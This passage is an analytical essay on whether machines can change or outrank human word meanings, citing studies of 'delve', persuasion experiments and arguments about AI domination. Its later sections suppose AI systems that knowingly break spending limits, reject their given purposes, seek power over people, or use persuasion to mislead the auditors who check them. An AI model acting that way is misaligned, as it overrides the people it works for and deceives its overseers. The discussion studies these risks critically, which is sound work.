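People pick up words from machines. The best-known case is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which hundreds of stylistic words became sharply more common in 2023 and 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of words that language models favour.

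The effect is smaller in newspapers. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model complete the second halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021, and compared its words with those of the original writers. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared 16 times in the human samples and 5,180 times in the model's. He then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while a comparison set became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages but fell by about 30% in Japanese and Persian, perhaps because the mix of news sites had changed. Some of the words had been slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared.

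None of this shows that people have changed how they speak, because writers can paste in a machine's words without adopting them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that word counts also change with topics, fashions and who is writing.

Unscripted speech is better evidence. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous conversation. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar course before its release and that ChatGPT does not use unusually often or rarely. A year to eighteen months after the release, "delve" was about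 44% more common than estimated in science and technology podcasts (margin of error 22% to 63%). It was about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, though the education result was less certain. In a sample from all categories it was only 9% more common, and in sports podcasts it was slightly rarer than estimated.

The effect extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers repeated the analysis with imaginary release dates well before the real one and found no similar rise, so these words were probably not just continuing an earlier trend. Unlike "prompt", they did not spread because people were talking about AI. Still, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted English, leaves open whether such a rise comes from people using the tools or from a change in their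 own language.

Yakura and colleagues tested whether people adopt a chatbot's words by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed the chatbot's choice of words. People copy one another about as much, but one model can talk to millions of people. The researchers did not test whether the habit lasted until the next day.

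The rise in the use of "delve" did not last. By early 2026 podcasters in the general sample were using the word about 35% less than expected. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that its use in the abstracts of scientific preprints began to decline after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified it as a word that language models used unusually often. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Speakers may have started avoiding the word so that they would not sound like a machine.

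All these studies count how often people use a word, and they do not show that a machine has changed what any word means. "Delve" still means what it did in 2021, and in the experiment "mug" and "cup" were both correct names for the pictured object. To test for a change in meaning, researchers would need the chatbot to call widowers "bachelors", and would then have to see whether the players later did the same among themselves and corrected anyone who objected. "Delve" may have gained a new association, because it can now suggest that a machine wrote the sentence. But people created that association by talking about machines, and no model was using the word to convey it.

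### Deferring to a machine

A machine could affect meaning more directly if people deferred to it as they defer to tree experts about what counts as an "elm". In the closing chapter of their book, Cappelen and Dever argue that some experts could be artificial if experts help determine what our words apply to and artificial systems can have contents of their own.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a bolder idea, based on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's view that a mind can extend beyond the skull. On this view, if Lucie always relies on her phone for her friends' addresses, she believes that Nora lives in Pokfulam even before she looks it up. They suggest that someone with constant, easy access to an expert system might likewise possess its concepts. We could then hardly ask whether the system understands English better than its users, because it would be part of them. This seems too generous.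 A student who can phone a botanist at any moment can find out which tree is an elm, but if the line goes dead, she again can't tell.

People defer to experts in different ways. We ask a jeweller whether a ring is gold because she is likely to be right, but if she mistakes brass for gold, the ring is still brass. By contrast, when a competition's rules say that the winner is whoever the judges choose, the judges' choice makes someone the winner. A machine that people trusted like the jeweller could find out what their words apply to, whereas one that they treated like the judges would help to determine it.

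Cappelen and Dever use a story about a bank to show how strange the second case could become. The bank's program at first looks for loans that applicants are likely to default on, and then for loans that would be costly to accept. Finally, the programmers train it to improve the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, but nobody knows any longer what feature of an application the program looks for. Saying that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's health would explain why it looks for some feature, but not which one. If a human adviser gave this answer, we would think he was hiding his method.

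Suppose that the bank's staff start calling the applicants whom this program rejects "ambers". If "amber" just means "applicant whom the program rejects", the program's decision determines who is an amber. Every employee might misread Lucie's file and believe that she is an amber when the program accepted her. All the speakers would then be wrong about what their word applies to, and the program's output would be right. This is a counterexample to step 2 if the step covers extension as well as meaning. But like Archimedes with his lump of metal, the employees are right about what their word means. The program has authority over the word only because they gave it that authority, and they could take it away by using the word for something else.

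If instead "amber" means "applicant with the hidden feature that the program looks for", the program can make mistakes, as the jeweller can. The employees would then use the word without knowing what ambers have in common, much as people in 1750 used "water" without knowing its chemical composition. But the hidden feature, unlike water's composition, might be too complicated for any human to grasp.

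### When humans are the foreigners

Humans set the standard for what English words mean and machines have to learn it, but in a code that only machines used, the machines might set the standard and humans would have to learn it. Suppose two warehouse systems, trained to move goods quickly, start using the signal "77" before certain deliveries. The engineers think it means that a crate is heavy, but one system sends it only for fragile crates, and the other slows down when it receives it. If the systems have a practice that fixes what "77" means, the engineers are wrong, just as tourists can be wrong about a local word. The engineers can rewrite the software, but this would only change what the signal means from then on.

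It isn't clear that the systems have such a practice. One of them might send "77" for a crate of bricks. This is a mistake only if something makes it wrong, and the systems may have nothing like the corrections English speakers use to hold one another to a word's meaning. Their training supplies one possible standard, since "77" presumably survived because it helped the systems meet their goal. But Cappelen and Dever's objection to the adviser applies here too, because fast delivery explains why the systems use the signal without establishing what the signal is about.

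They also imagine programs that adjust their own goals. We could explain such a program's outputs by the higher goal that guides the adjustments, but if the program can adjust that goal too, we need a still higher one. Each explanation is more abstract than the last, and we learn less from it about what the program is responding to. So humans might know exactly why a machine code exists without being able to translate any message in it.

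If a machine code did have meanings of its own, steps 1 to 4 would apply to it with the roles reversed, so no human could understand the code better than the machines collectively do. The machines would still have no authority over English, just as French speakers have none over German.

### Changing a word without having been right about it

Collins invented "typlop grubston" as an example of words that nobody would ever write. He then typed a few sentences describing typlop grubston as a beautiful country with impressive mountains, and his computer began suggesting completions of the name. He remarks that if later systems are trained on his article, the phrase might slightly influence everyone's predictive text. If people then started using "typlop grubston" for any imaginary holiday destination, machines would have helped to give English a new expression, one that had no established meaning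 beforehand for them to get right.

The word "bachelor" already has a meaning that a machine can get wrong. Suppose that chatbots start calling widowers bachelors in 2030, their users copy them, and by 2060 parents are teaching children to use the word this way. The sentence "some widowers are bachelors" would be false in the English of 2030 and true in the English of 2060. The chatbots would have changed the language without discovering anything about it, because the sentence became true only through people copying their usage. Some philosophers think that later usage can settle what a word meant earlier, but even on their view, the chatbots would have been right in 2030 only because of what people did afterwards.

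A chatbot that announced a new meaning for "bachelor" would probably have no more power over the word than Augustus had over Latin. It would be more likely to succeed if it used the word in the new way without comment, as the chatbot in the experiment did with "mug". But "delve" became less popular around the time that people found out it was coming from chatbots.

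## Whether the limit would stop a powerful system from dominating humans

Step 5 is the claim that a system that cannot surpass humans in language cannot dominate them. In this argument, surpassing humans means being right about what words mean where the speakers as a body are wrong. Conquerors and rulers have not needed to do this to impose outcomes that people could not resist or reverse, and such cases count heavily against the claim. Augustus ruled the speakers of Latin although, by his own admission, he could not make a new Latin word. The Normans who conquered England in 1066 spoke French, and most of them surely knew less English than the peasants they ruled.

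A defender could answer that Augustus and the Normans already had a human command of language, which a machine has to acquire. But this replaces step 5 with a different claim, that a machine cannot dominate humans unless it *matches* them in language. Steps 1 to 4 give no reason to think that a machine cannot match them.

### Arguments from language to safety

Landgrebe and Smith think the limit would stop a powerful system from dominating humans. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) contrasts their book with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator". Their earlier article, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argued that general intelligence requires the ability to hold a human dialogue, and that no computer could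 do this except in very restricted settings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), their book treats mastery of language as also sufficient for general intelligence. The book's second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and the chapter on why machines will not master human language.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is how long to pause in a conversation. Fjelland (2024) explains in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* that the right length differs between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals. It may also depend on the other person's social standing, or on whether she has just looked at her phone. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can capture all this in a mathematical model, so nobody can program a computer to do it.

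But people often misjudge pauses. Simon makes a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith's broader claim that people cope with complex surroundings in a way machines never could. Nobody copes very well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and for hurricanes our best tools are imperfect computer models. Either imperfect models are good enough for coping, in which case machines can have them, or people don't cope either.

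Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about general intelligence, machines might still be able to dominate us. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, argues that computers might have a limited ability to cope and still outdo people at many tasks that help in gaining power. Fjelland accepts that machines will never have general intelligence but questions whether ruling the world requires it, pointing to the politicians of the last decade. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten argues that people build things they do not understand all the time, so if intelligent systems are too complex to model, it may mean that nobody will ever be able to prove one safe.

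The Wolfram Institute essay bases its argument on motivation instead. It describes much human conversation as a continuation of chimpanzee grooming, which maintains friendships and rank. A baby's first utterances express needs such as hunger and fear. ChatGPT has no such needs and never sends anyone its spontaneous thoughts. However, the essay acknowledges that developers have simulated a motivation to answer questions, and that someone may invent "an algorithm for artificial motivation".

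This is a large exception. A chess program has no desires, but it still responds to every threat to its king. Developers now train language models to carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. A system that reliably overcomes obstacles to a task could be dangerous if the obstacles included people, even if it had nothing like an animal's desires.

Collins also sees no reason why clever machines should want power. In an interview with Richards for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he said that this fear comes from James Bond stories and that very clever computers might turn out like the monks of Tibet. He thinks how they turn out depends on the kind of society that people give them. That is reasonable, but language models learn from text that depicts people who seek power as well as people who don't.

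Another possible reassurance is that human intelligence is collective. The University of Western Australia article says that groups can outperform even their ablest members when they combine different perspectives and coordinate well. It argues that AI systems will not soon surpass this collective capacity because they do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. But a ruler can dominate subjects who are collectively cleverer than he is if they fail to coordinate. Developers can also run many copies of a system and let them exchange messages, so AI systems need not work alone.

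Another argument is that a machine would need language before it became dangerous. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, considers an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system designs a more intelligent successor, which designs another, until people can no longer stop the process. He argues that each system would need a faculty for concepts and language much like ours, one that links words with rich experience in both directions. For example, the sight of a bank can call up the word "bank", and the word can call up the look of a bank, the smell of its lobby or the thought of a mortgage.

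He gives two reasons. First, people have stored most of their knowledge in words and diagrams, so a system that could not connect "light" with anything in the world could not use the equations of physics to build better hardware, and would have to rediscover much of science. Second, the system would have to foresee how people might try to stop it, including by deception, as when the Allies concealed that they had broken the German Enigma code.

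If Jilk is right, a machine with no grasp of human language is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion. But a system could meet his condition by understanding English about as well as an ordinary adult, which step 4 permits. He also limits the claim to intelligence explosions, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or a superintelligence that people build directly. He regards progress towards such a faculty for language as a warning sign, and in 2017 he thought no AI system had one. Today's models can describe photographs and produce pictures from descriptions, so they link words with images in both directions to some extent. Whether this is the faculty he meant is debatable, but his argument now seems more worrying than reassuring.

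### Making the rules and winning the game

The International Chess Federation sets the rules for its competitions, and they do not allow a player to castle, a special move of the king and a rook, while the king is in check. If a chess program produced the claim that players had always misunderstood this rule and could castle out of check, the claim would be false. No program can correct the players and their federation about the rules they have adopted. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's best programs beat every human player.

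Deep Blue beat Kasparov, even if it did so by brute force and not by humanlike intelligence, as Collins told Richards. To win, it had to choose good moves within the rules. It did not need authority over the rules or an understanding of chess like Kasparov's.

Chess programs do not dominate anyone, because a player can walk away from the board and the federation can keep programs out of its tournaments. The federation's power to exclude them does not come from its authority over the rules of chess. If it tried to defeat the programs by changing how the knight moves, they could practise under the new rules and would soon win again. Similarly, people may be able to protect themselves from an AI system by switching it off, but being right about what "switch off" means will not protect them.

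Researchers can measure how well people use language to change minds and raise money, even though English, unlike chess, has no rules for deciding who wins a conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed several reasons AI systems might become more persuasive than people. They can generate many replies and send only the best one, they never get tired, and they have no reputation to lose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models against skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

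In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. Other participants chatted about a non-political topic instead, as a baseline.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best performers from a tournament that had started with 1,154 such workers. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved people's ratings relative to the baseline and how much further the AI systems moved them.

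| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

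The second experiment tested whether the debaters could catch up. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them in the first experiment and see what it would have said in their place. They did only about one point better afterwards, which could have been chance. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Without that limit, the AI had produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken about a minute and a half over each message.

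The AI's lead therefore seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the AI's advantage might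 be smaller face to face or against a trusted friend. The advantage is also recent, since a 2023 review that the researchers cite found that earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people.

These results count against step 5 because the AI's advantage did not depend on knowing the meaning of any English word better than the participants did. It had to use "tax" and "hospital" as they did, or they would not have followed its arguments. So a system can be better than expert humans at getting results with words without understanding those words more accurately than the community does. But moving an opinion by 13 points for a while is far from domination. The participants could end the conversation, and most of them presumably returned to roughly their earlier views.

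### Institutions, money and machinery

Temporary persuasion can still have permanent effects. If a system convinced enough of a bank's customers that the bank was about to fail, they might withdraw their money and cause it to fail, and changing their minds later would not save it.

Fjelland quotes a 2023 open letter asking whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed it, is known for the view that money, laws and states exist because large numbers of people believe the same stories about them. If he is right, a system that told stories better than people do might also gain power over these institutions. In the bank example, the system would need no authority over the meaning of "bank" or "deposit", and it could frighten the customers only because these words kept their ordinary meanings.

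Institutions consist of more than stories, however. A bank has vaults and passwords, and a will needs witnesses however well it is written. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive system may be unable to reach its intended audience, because platforms check who is using them. They also think the power may go to other humans. Rich campaigns could buy the most persuasive systems, and the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. People might then be controlled by whoever owned the systems.

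Language is also only one source of power. A system could transfer money with a stolen password, stop a factory by rewriting its control software, or use a robot to lock a door. A password opens an account whether or not whoever enters it understands it. Step 5 would have to exclude all of these, but a limit on how well a system can understand English does not exclude any of them.

### Relying on machines that understand less

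Collins worries instead that people will give machines unwarranted authority. His book *Artifictional Intelligence: Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* includes tests such as asking a computer what a pronoun refers to. He told Richards that these tests are "disenchantment devices", because they stop people being enchanted by a computer's apparent intelligence. Language models now handle such questions well, so a user who relied on these tests might end up more enchanted than before.

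Fjelland describes how people can become dependent on a machine that has no understanding. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with the most modern navigation equipment. About an hour into the voyage, the antenna for its satellite positioning came out of place. The equipment kept giving positions, but they were wrong, and the crew followed them for thirty hours. The officer on duty failed to see an important buoy but trusted the equipment so much that he did not report this. The ship ran aground on a sandbank.

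The crew could have overruled the equipment at any time, so it did not dominate them. But Fjelland worries that people lose skills they stop using. He gives the example of a flight to Buffalo whose autopilot switched off because the plane was losing lift. The captain reacted quickly but pulled the control lever when he should have pushed it, and everyone on board died. A pilot who can no longer fly without the autopilot still has the right to overrule it, but may not be able to do so safely.

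People's ability to read and write could also decline. Fjelland thinks that people come to understand a subject partly by writing about it in their own words, and that they may lose this ability if chatbots write for them. If legislators could no longer draft a law or follow a long one, they would have to ask a machine whether the text did what they wanted, even though its words would still mean what English speakers meant by them. Humans getting worse at language would be enough for this to happen, even if no machine surpassed them.

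### What authority over meaning secures

If step 2 is right, people remain the standard for what their instructions mean. If a charity tells an AI system to offer empty flats to bachelors first and the system offers them to widowers, it cannot justify this by claiming that everyone has misunderstood the word "bachelor". The same is true of "stop", "ask before you spend anything" and "leave that file alone". However intelligent the system is, it cannot discover that "stop" has always meant "continue". People can therefore write tests and contracts in ordinary words and be justified in saying that a system has failed a test or broken a contract.

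This authority has the same limits for instructions as for other uses of words. If a museum tells a system to list everything in its collection made of gold, the system may correctly include a statue that every curator thought was brass. The curators should accept the correction, since whether the statue is gold depends on what the metal is. If somebody tells a system to keep "a small reserve" of cash, usage may not settle whether £900 is small. The system could choose whichever borderline amount suited its other goals, and nobody could prove that it had misused the word.

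The words of an instruction may also differ from what the person who gave it intended. A hospital poster might read "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". If the literal reading is the correct one, a system that followed it would send patients home untreated, which is the opposite of what the hospital wanted. English speakers collectively have authority over what the sentence means, but the person who wrote the poster is a better authority on its purpose. A useful assistant has to understand both the meaning and the purpose, and ask when they conflict.

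### Understanding an instruction without following it

The limit would not make a system obey humans, because a system can understand a rule and still break it. A burglar understands a "Keep out" sign as well as the owner does. Breaking a rule deliberately requires knowing what counts as breaking it, so understanding a rule better can make someone better at disobeying it.

A simple calculation shows how the same can be true of a machine. An AI system has instructions to finish a report and to spend no more than £100. Plan A stays within the limit and has a 60% chance of finishing the report. Plan B costs £140 and has a 90% chance. The system chooses the plan with the higher score, which is the chance of finishing the report minus a penalty *w* for breaking the limit:

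score of A = 0.6

score of B = 0.9 − *w*

If training has made *w* equal to 0.5, plan B scores 0.4 and the system keeps to the limit. If *w* is 0.1, plan B scores 0.8 and the system overspends. It understands "no more than £100" equally well in both cases. In fact, it has to recognise that plan B breaks the limit in order to subtract the penalty. What differs is how much the instruction counts in its choice, and no dictionary or survey of English speakers could change that. (Real systems seldom have a single number like *w* that anyone can look up, which makes the problem harder.)

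The persuasion experiments contain a harmless example of an instruction that models did not follow. To slow the AI down, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models roughly how long to make their messages, aiming for an average of 51 words. The models complied only loosely, and some regularly wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

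new target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations it has completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. By the end, the messages averaged 55 words.

The models were probably bad at controlling length, not unwilling to follow instructions. They already knew what "51 words" means. The researchers knew too, so they could tell that the messages were too long, but understanding the phrase didn't let them get the length they wanted. They had to ask for something different to get close to it.

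A more capable system might also evaluate whether it should follow an instruction at all. Jilk argues that a superintelligence with a humanlike ability to form concepts would form a concept of itself and would probably question its own values and purposes. This might be good if its developers had given it a bad purpose, but it could equally reject a good purpose that it fully understood.

People would then have to notice that the system had broken a rule. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could use its persuasive abilities on its auditors. An auditor who asks whether the system kept to its spending limit knows exactly what her question means, and the system could not correct her about that. But it could send her a long, fluent answer full of checkable claims, and in the experiments people could hardly tell which of those claims were false.
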